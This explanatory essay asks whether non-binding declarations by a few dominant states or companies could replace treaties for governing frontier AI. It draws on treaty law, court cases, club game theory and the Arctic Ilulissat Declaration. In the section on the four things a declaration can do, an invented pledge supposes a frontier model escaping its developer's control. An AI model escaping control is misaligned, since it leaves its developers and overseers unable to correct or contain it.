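# Non-binding declarations by a few leading actors as an alternative to treaties for governing frontier AI

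## What a non-binding declaration is and how it differs from a treaty

A non-binding declaration is a joint public statement of intent that the parties have no legal duty to follow. States that dominate a new field sometimes issue one where others would like a treaty, and they often add that existing law is enough. The five coastal states of the Arctic Ocean did this in the Ilulissat Declaration of 2008. Companies make similar statements, usually called voluntary commitments. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, six technology companies agreed to outside audits without taking on a legal duty to undergo them. Can a few dominant actors govern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, with such statements?

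How a non-binding declaration differs from a treaty is largely a political question of who signs and who doesn't, but it is also partly a legal one. A text with no binding force can still change how a court interprets a treaty, and a company that breaks a public promise may have that promise used against it in a domestic lawsuit.

### Consent, breach and withdrawal

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, is now trying to define agreements that are not legally binding. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) reports that the Commission's drafting committee settled on a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates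 no rights or obligations, and has no other binding effect, under international law.

| | Treaty | Non-binding declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The state accepts legal obligations, through someone with authority to commit it | The government endorses a text and accepts no legal obligation |
| Ratification | Many treaties need it after signature, often with a vote in parliament | None |
| Breach | A violation of international law | A broken political promise |
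| Remedies | Claims for cessation and reparation, countermeasures, sometimes a court | Protest, publicity, an end to cooperation |
| Withdrawal | On the treaty's own terms; if it has none, only where the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it | At any time |

Treaties and non-binding declarations differ less in practice than on paper. For example, signing a treaty often obliges a state to do very little. Until it ratifies, the state must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it owes little more than a state that has endorsed a declaration. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) counts eighteen countries and the European Union among the signatories of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and no ratifications by March 2026.

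A treaty does not guarantee that a court will rule on a breach. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, hears a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, so many breaches never reach it. But a breach does give the injured state the right to take countermeasures, meaning it may suspend obligations of its own towards the state that broke the treaty. If a government abandons a declaration, the others may do only what they were already free to do, such as cancelling a visit or closing a joint programme.

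### How courts tell the two apart

In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels and discussed the continental shelf of the Aegean Sea. They gave the press a joint communiqué, which neither had signed or initialled, saying they had decided that the International Court of Justice should resolve the shelf question. Greece relied on the communiqué to bring the case alone the following year. Turkey responded that a joint communiqué is not an agreement under international law.

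The International Court of Justice (1978) did not accept this as a general proposition. It knew of no rule that stops a communiqué from being an international agreement, and said that the answer depends above all on its "actual terms" and the circumstances in which the parties drew it up. Both the terms and the circumstances counted against Greece. Before the meeting, Turkey had offered only to go to the Court jointly, under a special agreement defining the issues. The communiqué provided for more talks between experts. Afterwards, Greek diplomats also said a special agreement was necessary, and they seem never to have claimed, until Greece filed its case, that the communiqué gave it a right to sue alone. The Court concluded that the prime ministers had made no immediate and unconditional commitment to let either side bring the case alone. It left open what other implications their communiqué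 might have.

In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice held that a document as informal as the minutes of a meeting was binding. The foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had signed the minutes at Doha in December 1990. Under them, the Saudi king would continue mediating until May 1991, after which the parties could take their dispute over islands and sea boundaries to the Court. Bahrain's minister later stated that he had meant to sign only a "statement recording a political understanding", and that his country's constitution would not have let him do more. The Court found it unnecessary to consider his intentions, because the minutes went beyond summarising the discussion and listed commitments the governments had accepted, which created rights and obligations. The Court also rejected Bahrain's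 argument that Qatar's six-month delay in applying to register the minutes with the UN showed they were not binding.

When the Court explained why the minutes were an agreement, it first noted that they reaffirmed earlier obligations, which ought to worry anyone who drafts declarations. A reaffirmation states that existing law applies to the matter, and on its own it adds nothing to enforce. But these minutes also gave a mediator a task, set a time limit and laid down conditions for going to court, and together these terms amounted to a treaty.

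A document can also be labelled a treaty without being one. In a case between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea, the International Court of Justice (2025) held by fourteen votes to one that a "Convention" purporting to fix the two countries' frontiers was not a treaty having the force of law between them. Some of its terms suggested an intention to make a binding agreement, but the court noted that the two states had never given effect to its provisions and had not behaved like parties to a treaty in decades of further negotiation. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the Qatar case, in which the court gave later conduct almost no weight. The most likely explanation is that the Doha minutes were clear and the "Convention" was not, so the judges had more need of other evidence.

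Governments usually try to prevent arguments over a text's legal status by stating in it that it is not legally binding. According to Fife, the drafting committee regards such a statement as "normally sufficient" to identify the signatories' intention. The word "normally" is a compromise. The Commission's rapporteur had first proposed treating an express statement as enough, and one view in the committee favoured a presumption that a text containing one does not bind. Other members feared that this would let governments attach a disclaimer to a text that sets out obligations. A clause sending disputes to a court, for example, would be hard to reconcile with the disclaimer. The committee also noted that when a text stays open to new participants, those who join later may not share the intention of those who negotiated it. All this is provisional, and the Commission has left the detailed list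 of indicators for a later session.

### Four things a declaration can do

Sentences within the same declaration can have different legal consequences because governments use them for different purposes. Some may restate existing law, as in this invented example: "We recall that the prohibition on the use of force applies to attacks that AI systems carry out." Such a sentence neither creates nor removes a duty. It is more valuable when it refers to a detailed treaty with hundreds of articles than when there is little law to recall.

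General international law, such as the rules on the use of force and on human rights, applies to what states do with AI, but fewer rules have been made specifically for AI. The UNESCO recommendation, which 193 countries endorsed, and the recommendation of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, are themselves non-binding. Golpayegani and colleagues point out that both address governments, not companies. A declaration recalling these recommendations would therefore reaffirm only non-binding commitments.

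Signatories may also use a declaration to interpret an existing treaty duty, as in "We understand the duty to review new weapons to cover every major update of a model already in service." The duty already exists, and the signatories choose one meaning for it. They can easily present this as restatement, since people in a legal dispute rarely describe their own reading as contested. A fair test is whether any party to the treaty would have disputed the sentence the day before the declaration.

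A declaration can also contain promises that go beyond existing law, such as "Each of us will inform the others within 72 hours if a frontier model escapes its developer's control." A signatory that stays silent for a month breaks its promise but not the law, unless a court finds the text binding, as the Court found the Doha minutes in 1994. Outsiders can check a promise that has a deadline and a named duty, but a page of such promises also looks more like the commitments in those minutes. Governments that fear being legally bound tend to write "we intend to explore" instead, which nobody can check.

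Finally, the signatories may signal that they do not want a treaty, for example by writing "We see no need for a new treaty on frontier AI." No signatory can breach this statement, and any of them may open treaty talks the next day. But it can discourage other governments from spending years on negotiations, because a treaty is worth much less without the states whose conduct matters most. How convincing the statement is depends on the law the signatories have restated and the promises they have made to fill its gaps.

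### Indirect legal effects and their limits

A non-binding declaration can have legal effect by influencing how a treaty is interpreted. Under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account any later agreement between the parties about its meaning, and any later practice that establishes such an agreement. According to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019), which annexes conclusions drafted by the International Law Commission, this later agreement need not be legally binding, and a common understanding is enough if the parties know of it and accept it. Its weight depends among other things on how clear and specific it is, so a statement that "international law applies to AI" would carry very little weight.

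The agreement must, however, be between all the parties to the treaty. If five of a treaty's 150 parties declare what one of its articles means, they have not produced an agreement under Article 31(3). Their reading is at most a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32, which an interpreter may consult but which cannot settle the meaning for the other 145. A signatory of the declaration that never joined the treaty does not count even for this purpose. Even unanimous parties are limited, because under the UN General Assembly's conclusions they are presumed to be interpreting their treaty, not amending it.

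Under the same conclusions, a party's silence may count as acceptance of a practice when the circumstances call for some reaction. An interpretation of a treaty that began with five states could therefore become the common one if they act on it openly for years and the other parties don't object despite having every reason to respond. This gives a state that dislikes a declaration it had no part in making a legal reason, as well as a political one, to object in writing.

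The International Law Commission (2024) listed the "(potential) legal effects" of non-binding texts as a subject in its first report, but Oyarzabal (2024), a member of the Commission, expressed reservations about using them even to interpret other rules. He argued that they are neither treaties nor a source of law, and that the Commission should be wary of building a regime for them that mirrors the one for treaties. This is a good argument against a general doctrine, but it seems weaker against Article 31(3), because there the treaty remains the only binding text and the declaration is merely evidence of what the parties take the treaty to mean. The drafting committee has postponed the question, though Fife explains that it put the words "as such" into its definition partly to leave room for legal effects of this kind.

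A state can also bind itself through a unilateral statement. In 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued over France's atmospheric nuclear tests, the French president and his ministers said publicly several times that France would stop these tests once that year's series was over. In the Nuclear Tests cases, the Court held that these statements were legally binding. It reasoned that a public undertaking binds a state that intends to take on an obligation, even if other states promise nothing in return and do not accept the undertaking.

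That proviso excludes most joint declarations. The Court added that it would read such statements narrowly where they limit a state's freedom of action. In 1986 one of its chambers, hearing a frontier dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, declined to hold Mali to a remark its president had made to the press, because the two countries could have concluded an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one. Signatories of a non-binding declaration have also chosen not to conclude an ordinary agreement, often explicitly. The doctrine applies more readily to a statement a leader makes afterwards, alone and without a disclaimer.

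### When the promise comes from a company

A frontier developer (a company that trains frontier AI models) cannot make a declaration of this sort under international law. Fife reports that the drafting committee deliberately kept private entities out of its work. Under the UN General Assembly's conclusions, the conduct of non-state actors is not practice that can establish the meaning of a treaty, although it may help in assessing what states have done. International rules mostly reach companies through the governments that regulate them. Golpayegani and colleagues contrast this with the European Union's AI Act, which directly binds companies on the EU market.

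So a developer that breaks a pledge violates no international law. It may still violate domestic law, and in one respect this makes a company's promise riskier than a state's, because a company cannot refuse the jurisdiction of its home courts.

Contract law is the most obvious way to enforce a company's public pledge, but probably the least useful. A press release usually creates no contract. A company can make its promise enforceable by writing it into a contract with a customer, a government buyer or an auditor, but then normally only the other party can sue, not the public.

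Consumer-protection law reaches further, because it looks at whether a business has misled its customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, which it has long taken to include broken privacy promises. It charged Facebook with breaking such promises, and the settlement, final in 2012, placed the company under a legally binding order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order. European law is more explicit about joint pledges. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a trader that advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then does not may be misleading consumers, if the commitment is "firm" rather than aspirational and can be verified, and if the breach could affect what the average consumer decides to buy.

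Investors have their own claim if a company makes a materially false statement and they lose money by trading on it. A developer that tells shareholders it tests every model before release, when it does not, takes a real legal risk. But American courts tend to dismiss suits over general statements of good intent, on the ground that no reasonable investor relies on them. This gives company lawyers a reason to prefer "we aim to" over "we will". A company can also announce that it is dropping a pledge before acting against it, and in most cases neither its customers nor its investors could then show that it had deceived them.

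## Why a small group may agree first, and how its text shapes the choices of later entrants

Governments constantly make promises that they may drop at any time, including on serious matters. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, calls informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation and points out that one of them settled the Cuban missile crisis.

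### What negotiators gain by staying informal

According to Lipson, governments choose informal agreements to reach a deal quickly and quietly, to avoid a visible national pledge and a fight over ratification, and to stay free to change or renounce the deal. These agreements are less credible than treaties because they stake a country's reputation less clearly on keeping its word.

SALT II, the second strategic arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, shows both the use and the weakness of an informal promise. President Carter signed it in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. His successor, Reagan, had attacked the treaty but announced in 1982 that the United States "would not undercut" it. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, describe how both sides then voluntarily followed its rules for several years, each on condition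 that the other did. By June 1985 Reagan was accusing the Soviet Union of testing a missile that the treaty prohibited, and the next year he abandoned the limits. The arrangement was easy to start and end because no legislature had to approve either step.

Some of the advantages are smaller than they first appear. Guzman and Meyer doubt that avoiding ratification explains much about why states choose non-binding agreements, because many governments can bind themselves without a difficult vote. An American president can conclude some binding agreements alone, a British-style cabinet normally controls its parliament, and an authoritarian ruler may not need anyone's approval. Easy exit also has a drawback, because a government's partners can leave as easily as it can.

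Guzman and Meyer's own explanation starts from the losses a breach causes. If a company breaks a contract, a court can make it pay damages, so the other side gains what the company loses. A state that breaks a treaty mostly loses reputation, which its partners do not gain, and retaliation usually hurts both sides. States that expect some breaches anyway may therefore prefer a weaker promise, because each breach then causes a smaller combined loss. Guzman and Meyer also argue that non-binding rules make it easier for a leading state to drop a rule it considers outdated and get others to follow without a formal renegotiation. That could be valuable for AI, which changes quickly, but it gives the leading state more control over the rule than anyone else has.

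The legal scholar Jacob Cogan, quoted in Koremenos (2014), puts this point more bluntly, saying that informal agreements "reallocate authority to match" differences in power that states cannot acknowledge formally. A small informal group does not have to maintain the nominal equality that states have in treaty negotiations. Koremenos also notes that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically tested what Lipson and other early writers said about informality, so these explanations are plausible but not established.

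Informality is also a matter of degree. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, distinguish how binding an agreement is, how precise it is, and how far it lets a third party interpret or enforce it. A non-binding text can still be very precise and give an outside inspector a role. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates an agreement's legal form from how much change it requires and whether anybody monitors that change. Negotiators can trade one for another, for instance by giving up legal force so that the agreement can require larger changes.

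*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) uses Raustiala's distinction between compliance, meaning that behaviour matches a rule, and effectiveness, meaning that the rule caused the behaviour. The distinction matters for judging results because signatories can comply perfectly with a declaration whose terms match what they were already doing.

### When a declaration is enough

In a coordination problem, everyone wants to do the same thing as everyone else, and nobody gains by deviating once the group has settled on a choice. Guzman and Meyer cite the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, a non-binding agreement under which 27 maritime authorities inspect ships in a common way. They also mention the Olympic Games, which several countries want to host. Once the International Olympic Committee, a private body, has picked a city, the losing countries don't stage rival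 games.

Choosing a common format for reporting AI incidents would be a coordination problem. A few large developers or governments could publish one, and most others would adopt it because a shared format is more useful than a slightly better private one. The founding members would still have an advantage over later entrants, since the format would suit their own systems. But the disagreement is only about which format to use, so it ends once someone chooses one.

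Restraint is harder. If an actor must give up something valuable, such as an early release date, for a benefit that everyone shares, then each actor does best by free-riding, which means benefiting from the others' restraint without restraining itself. Agreeing on a text solves very little in this case, because each actor is tempted to break the agreement as soon as it has signed.

### How large the first group has to be

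In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett used a model of this dilemma to ask which environmental treaties would survive without an outside enforcer. In a simple version, ten identical actors each decide whether to restrain themselves. An actor that does so loses 4 and gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. If *k* actors form a group and restrain themselves, each member ends up with *k* − 4 and each outsider with *k*.

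| Actors in the group | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets, if the others carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | no outsiders | 9 |

Four members only break even, so five is the smallest group that gains anything. Each of those five gets 1, while the five outsiders get 5 each for doing nothing. Members are tempted to leave a group of any size, because if the others carry on, a member that leaves gets back the 4 it gave up through restraint and loses only the 1 that its own restraint gave it, a net gain of 3.

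A group of five holds together only because the other four would abandon restraint if one member left. Four members gain nothing from restraint, so the member that left would fall from 1 to 0 instead of rising to 4. A group of six lacks this protection. If one member leaves, the other five still gain 1 each and would hurt themselves by stopping, and the member thinking of leaving knows this. Guzman and Meyer make the same point about large environmental agreements, where it is hard to believe that all the other parties would stop complying because one small country had cheated.

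Full restraint would be worth 60 in total, but the group of five produces only 30, most of which goes to outsiders. Barrett concluded that such agreements can attract many members only when full cooperation would add little to what states do anyway.

A small group can more easily benefit from agreeing first when some actors' restraint matters more than others'. If each dominant actor's restraint gives everyone a benefit of 2 instead of 1, three dominant actors already gain by agreeing among themselves, because each receives 6 and gives up 4. This is the best argument for letting a few leading developers or states go first. However, each member would still gain 2 more by leaving if the others continued.

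### Rewards for members only

A club is a small group that chooses its own members and agrees on terms before inviting others. It can reduce free-riding if it controls an excludable benefit, meaning one it can withhold from anyone who doesn't join or comply. Such benefits might include access to advanced chips or the results of members' security research.

Suppose membership of the original group brings an extra benefit of 3.5. A member that leaves still saves 3 but now loses the 3.5, so nobody leaves. Outsiders have the same reason to join, so the group grows to ten, and each member gets 9.5. Any extra benefit above 3 has the same effect.

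A smaller reward can reduce the club's size. With an extra 2 per member, a group of three already gains 1 each. Larger groups are unstable because if one member leaves, the rest still gain enough to continue, which makes it harder for them to threaten to end the club. The club therefore settles at three members, fewer than the five it would have had with no reward.

The threat to withhold also has to be believable. If a government denies chips to outsiders, its own chipmakers lose sales and will object. Research findings tend to leak, and members may not want to keep safety findings secret.

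### When one unrestrained actor is enough to cause the harm

In the cases discussed so far, each additional actor's restraint helps a little, but some risks work differently. If any one of ten developers could release a model that causes a catastrophe, restraint by the other nine may achieve nothing. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because the least careful actor determines the result for everyone.

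In the model, restraint still lowers an actor's payoff by 4, but each actor now gets 10 if all ten restrain themselves and nothing otherwise, so full restraint leaves each with 6. If only nine restrain themselves, each of them ends up with −4, so a small group is worthless by itself. But the incentive to free-ride is gone, because the tenth actor gets 6 by joining the other nine and 0 by staying out.

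The remaining problem is trust. An actor should restrain itself only if it thinks the chance that all nine others will do the same is above 40 per cent. If each of the nine independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that they all do is about 39 per cent, just below that threshold. Inspections may matter more here than penalties, since nobody who trusts the others wants to cheat.

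An actor that doesn't believe in the danger has reason to refuse. If it values safety at 3 while the others value it at 10, restraint leaves it 1 worse off, but its refusal ruins the arrangement for everyone. The other nine each stand to gain 6, so they could easily pay it to join, but it may then demand much more than 1.

Frontier AI probably involves risks both from a race between developers and from the release of models that anyone can use to make a weapon. Slowing the race helps somewhat even if one developer keeps racing, but caution elsewhere cannot offset a single release of such a model. An agreement among a small group could therefore work tolerably well against the first risk and be useless against the second.

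### How the order of entry affects the terms

In the model, restraint is all or nothing, but in practice signatories also have to decide how strict their text should be. Suppose five states prefer strictness levels of 9, 8, 7, 3 and 2 out of 10, and each will accept any text up to its preferred level but nothing stricter. If all five must agree, the text comes out at 2, whereas if the three keenest states start without the others, it comes out at 7.

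The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that admitting states in sequence, the keenest first, can therefore produce deeper cooperation than inviting everyone at once. The example shows why the founding members can keep their advantage when others join. Before a text exists, a unanimity rule limits the terms to what the most reluctant state will accept. Once the founders have agreed on a text at 7, the same rule protects it, because any of them can veto a weaker one. Even majority voting leaves the text at 7 when the other two states join, since 7 is the middle preference of the five. If two more states that prefer 2 also joined, the middle preference would fall to 3. Founders who want to keep a strict text therefore have to consider both whom they admit and which voting rule they use.

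The states that prefer 3 and 2 might accept 7 to gain a benefit reserved for members, or because they learn from the founding members' experience that strict rules are less burdensome than they feared. If neither happens, they stay out. Three states at 7 may still do more good than five at 2, unless the risk is a weakest-link one. In that case, a universal text at 2 gives some protection, while a club at 7 gives none if the two states outside it are unrestrained.

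The argument for starting small also assumes that the founding members are the ones that want strict terms. Suppose instead that the dominant actors are the two that prefer 3 and 2. They write a text at 2 and invite the rest, who can sign it or stay outside. If changes need unanimity, the state that prefers 2 can block any attempt to tighten it.

Universal talks under unanimity would also have produced 2, so in this case starting with a small group doesn't weaken the text. It does affect later changes, because founding members who control the amendment rules can prevent a majority vote among all five, which would have produced 7. The three keener states can still write their own text at 7, but they would have very little to restrain if the frontier developers are all in the other two countries.

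Raustiala notes that powerful states can usually shape commitments to their liking, so an agreement's average depth may hide that it requires more of weak states than of strong ones. A declaration on frontier AI could look strict because most of its signatories promised a lot about models they do not have.

### Joining under pressure

States may join a club even when its creation has made them worse off, so a long list of later entrants does not show that the terms were good for them. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber explained why in *Ruling the World* (2000). Suppose a state values the situation before the club existed at 5, joining the club at 4, and remaining outside once the club exists at 2. It would have voted against creating the club. But once the founding members go ahead, the old situation is no longer available, and the state has to choose between 4 and 2. It joins, voluntarily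 in a sense, and is worse off than before the club existed.

One of Gruber's cases was Mexico. On his account, after the United States and Canada agreed on free trade in 1988, Mexico could only ask to join, because it could not restore the earlier situation in which neither neighbour had privileged access to the other's market.

An observer sees only a new signature, so this looks the same as a member joining for an excludable benefit. The cases differ in how the club affects outsiders. They gain from its restraint in the group-size model, but in Gruber's example its existence lowers their payoff by 3. A promise among leading developers to test their models more carefully would help people in countries that didn't take part, but an agreement to sell chips only to one another's customers could leave those countries worse off, and many might then hurry to sign.

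Gruber's mechanism works only if the founding members gain by going ahead without the outsider. If they need everyone to join, as with a weakest-link risk, the last actor to join can demand a say in the terms. A state that hosts no frontier developer doesn't have this leverage.

Shaffer and Pollack argue that smaller states often respond to an agreement between powerful ones by turning to another international body whose rules suit them better, and that they may write non-binding texts there to undermine the original agreement. Powerful states can respond by negotiating with them one at a time and playing them off against each other. Even a state that gives in and signs may not do what it promised, since the people who hold power at home may have different interests from the officials who negotiated. A founding group that counts signatures could go years without noticing that a state has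 not complied.

### Legitimacy and slow talks

Many people would object to a club even if it left outsiders better off, because its members chose themselves and no one authorised them to decide on risks that everyone bears. In AI, the actors best placed to found a club also profit most from the technology, so they have an interest in weak rules on its dangers or in rules that handicap later competitors. States that join later may be allowed to attend meetings but not to renegotiate the text.

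Defenders usually reply that universal talks take too long and may end with nothing. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, give figures from trade negotiations. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 per cent. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to achieve a cut of 38 per cent. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight, a very long time in AI development, to enter into force.

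These examples show that universal talks are slow, but not that they fail. The later trade round cut tariffs more deeply among far more countries, and it also covered services and intellectual property. The reply is also weaker when the founding members are the reason a universal agreement is out of reach. If the leading AI states refuse to negotiate a treaty, they can hardly justify their club by citing the lack of one.

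A small group's declaration need not be the final arrangement. The Arctic coastal states, for instance, later negotiated a binding fisheries agreement with outsiders. Later entrants need a way to change the text, which is much easier to secure at the beginning, while the founding members still want signatures.

### Clubs and central institutions for AI

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI head Sam Altman have both called for an international body for advanced AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Researchers disagree about whether such a body would do better than a collection of smaller groups.

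Cihon and colleagues think a central institution could prevent contradictory rules like those that arose when the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Poorer countries could also take part more easily if they had one set of meetings to attend instead of dozens. But Cihon and colleagues expect talks on a central AI body to be especially slow, because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments do. A badly designed institution could also survive for decades and block better ones.

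Cihon and colleagues worry most about the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations few so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. As in the example with five states, the universal text was limited to what one reluctant state could accept, and the United States later withdrew anyway. Cihon and colleagues think that a "critical mass" approach, in which the states that matter most agree on separate pieces of the problem, might achieve both wide membership and strict rules. They leave the question open and recommend watching whether the existing patchwork organises itself or proves inadequate.

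Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, are more confident that a central body would be premature. They favour many overlapping groups, so that the others can continue if one fails, and governments can learn from what works. Clubs fit this approach, including those that AI developers form among themselves. Kerry and colleagues also want poorer countries to have more access to the bodies that write technical standards, partly because the standards would otherwise lack legitimacy.

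They take the internet as a model because it has no central governing body and works through common protocols agreed by loosely organised groups. The comparison seems weaker for restraint than for standards. A network has every reason to follow the internet's protocols, since ignoring them would cut it off, but a developer that ignores a pledge to delay a dangerous model gets to market first.

Choosing the members of the first group is also difficult. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and recommend building coalitions outward from a core. But they also say that any broad agreement on military AI must involve the United States and China, which are not like-minded. A core of American allies could agree on a stricter text but would leave Chinese developers unrestrained. A core of the United States and China would include the developers that matter most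 but would probably agree on much less.

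## The Ilulissat Declaration: five Arctic states reject a new treaty

On 2 August 2007, two Russian mini-submarines reached the seabed at the North Pole, and one of them planted a Russian flag there. The flag gave Russia no right to the Pole, but melting ice was opening the region to ships and drilling rigs, and newspapers began to write about a race for Arctic minerals. In May 2008, the five coastal states of the Arctic Ocean, known as the Arctic Five (Canada, Denmark, Norway, Russia and the United States), met in the Greenlandic town of Ilulissat. They declared that existing law governed the ocean and that they saw no need for a new comprehensive regime.

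The most detailed account of the declaration and its effects is Rahbek-Clemmensen and Thomasen's *Learning from the Ilulissat Initiative* (2018), which draws on internal papers of the Danish foreign ministry and interviews with 24 people from seven of the eight Arctic states. Sixteen were civil servants and only two represented NGOs. The study is part of a research programme for Denmark's defence ministry and the parties behind its defence policy, and it advises Denmark to preserve the group of five. Its conclusion that the group became useful and fairly harmless therefore deserves some scepticism. Its findings are more credible where they contradict Denmark's story of a diplomatic triumph, as they do on several points.

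### The law and its gaps in 2007

International law already covered the Arctic Ocean in 2007. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a treaty of 320 articles, gives coastal states exclusive rights to fish and minerals out to 200 nautical miles. Under Article 76, a state can also claim the seabed beyond that line where it naturally prolongs the state's land territory. The state sends geological data to a commission of scientists, which assesses how far the shelf extends, and neighbours whose claims overlap must settle the boundary between themselves. The claim covers only the seabed, so the water above remains high seas, where ships of any country may sail and fish.

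De La Fayette (2008), in *Oceans Governance in the Arctic*, argued on this basis that the Convention had already established the legal regime for the region and that people had greatly exaggerated the risk of conflict. This seems right about who owns what, but less convincing about safety and the environment, where rules were weak or missing. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, had only non-binding guidelines for ships in polar ice. The Arctic states had few arrangements for rescuing people at sea together, and nobody regulated fishing on the high seas around the Pole.

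The obvious place to fill these gaps was the Arctic Council, which the Arctic Five had founded in 1996 with Finland, Iceland and Sweden. Six Indigenous organisations sit on it as permanent participants, with a right to full consultation but no vote. The Council was good at studying problems, and its 2004 assessment of Arctic warming had alerted people around the world. But its members had excluded military security from its mandate. They took all decisions by consensus, and each government then chose whether to carry them out.

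### The proposal for an Arctic treaty

After Russia planted its flag on the seabed at the North Pole, a growing number of academics, environmental groups and politicians called for a treaty modelled on the 1959 Antarctic Treaty. That treaty and its later protocols prohibit military activity, new territorial claims and mining across the continent. Many proposals for an Arctic version never specified its terms. The common idea was a binding UN treaty on the environment, resources and security that would give countries outside the region a share in decisions.

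Most specialists thought the analogy with Antarctica was poor. Antarctica is land with no permanent population, and in 1959 few people had economic interests there. The Arctic is mostly ocean, so the law of the sea applies to it. Arctic states have jurisdiction over the surrounding land and coastal waters, and the people who live there have rights under national and international law. Companies and navies have also operated in the region for decades. A treaty on the Antarctic model would therefore have required the coastal states to surrender rights they already held, and nobody could force them to.

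Some supporters of a treaty accepted much of this. In October 2008 the European Parliament adopted a resolution that took the Antarctic Treaty as its inspiration but acknowledged that people live in the Arctic, according to a summary by Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work. The resolution suggested that a treaty should at least cover the unpopulated and unclaimed area at the centre of the Arctic Ocean. Most of the usual objections are much weaker there, because nobody lives in the area and no state has jurisdiction over its waters, although the coastal states expected to claim a large part of the seabed. The analogy with Antarctica was therefore poor for the Arctic as a whole but fairly reasonable for the central waters, where the Arctic Five themselves later sought a binding agreement on fishing.

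### How Denmark brought the five together

Denmark's foreign minister, Per Stig Møller, asked his diplomats for an initiative soon after the Russian dive. He saw Denmark as the weak party in the region, unable to do much if another country began drilling off Greenland without permission. Norway was working on its own plan, and on 30 August invited officials from the coastal states to an informal meeting in Oslo. Danish diplomats feared this would end their more ambitious idea. On 10 September they and Greenland's home-rule government invited ministers to Ilulissat, presenting the meeting as a follow-up to Oslo.

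Denmark invited only the coastal states, arguing that Finland and Sweden had no direct interest in the Arctic Ocean. The format also suited Denmark because Norway chaired the Arctic Council at the time and would naturally have led any talks held there.

The other governments took some persuading, but all of them stood to lose influence if outsiders gained a vote on how to govern the ocean. Russia also wanted stability because it needed Western companies to extract its Arctic oil and gas. Greenland, which might one day become independent, opposed a treaty that could move decisions away from the Arctic and restrict its plans for energy and industry.

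The speed of the process also helped. According to Rahbek-Clemmensen and Thomasen, many potential opponents did not know about it, did not yet see why it mattered, or lacked the resources to stop it. American diplomats reported in a leaked cable, US Embassy Copenhagen's *Deputy Secretary's Participation at Arctic Ocean Conference in Greenland* (2008), that the outcome was "never in doubt" because all the participants had negotiated the text before ministers arrived in Greenland.

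### What the five states wrote

The Arctic Ocean Conference's *The Ilulissat Declaration* (2008), adopted on 28 May, is about two pages long. The five states begin by saying that their sovereignty, sovereign rights and jurisdiction over large areas of the Arctic Ocean put them in "a unique position" to deal with its changes. For their own waters, this is little more than a description of the law. But it does not justify their speaking for the whole ocean, because they have no more rights on the high seas at its centre than Japan or Iceland.

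The five states then recall that "an extensive international legal framework" applies to the ocean, and mention the outer limits of the continental shelf, the marine environment, freedom of navigation and scientific research. They commit to this framework and to "the orderly settlement of any possible overlapping claims". For Canada, Denmark, Norway and Russia, which were parties to UNCLOS, this reaffirmed treaty obligations. It meant slightly more for the United States, which was not a party. Deputy Secretary of State John Negroponte told the meeting that the United States treated UNCLOS as customary international law, which binds states through their general practice even if they have not signed a treaty. The commitment to orderly settlement has no deadline and provides for no court, but it refers to a framework with detailed rules and a working procedure for shelf claims.

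The five states then wrote the declaration's best-known sentence, "We therefore see no need to develop a new comprehensive international legal regime". The word "comprehensive" left room for narrower treaties. The word "therefore" is harder to defend, because clear rules on who owns the seabed do not show that there are adequate rules on oil spills or ships in ice. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, came close to admitting this in the closed session. According to the American cable, he said the legal "toolbox" in UNCLOS was not adequate, although he thought the coastal states needed to set and carry out policies rather than write a treaty.

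Most of the remaining sentences are promises that nobody could check. The five states "will take steps" to protect the environment, "intend to work together" through the IMO on shipping and "will work to promote safety of life at sea". SWP (2008), a German foreign-policy institute, noted that the states were cautious about naming concrete environmental measures. It also thought that rejecting a treaty made sense from their point of view, because more regulation would limit what they could do with the ocean's resources.

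The declaration has no clause stating that it is not legally binding, but its wording is so general that the omission probably makes no difference. The treaty database of Singapore's Centre for International Law lists the declaration's entry into force as "not applicable".

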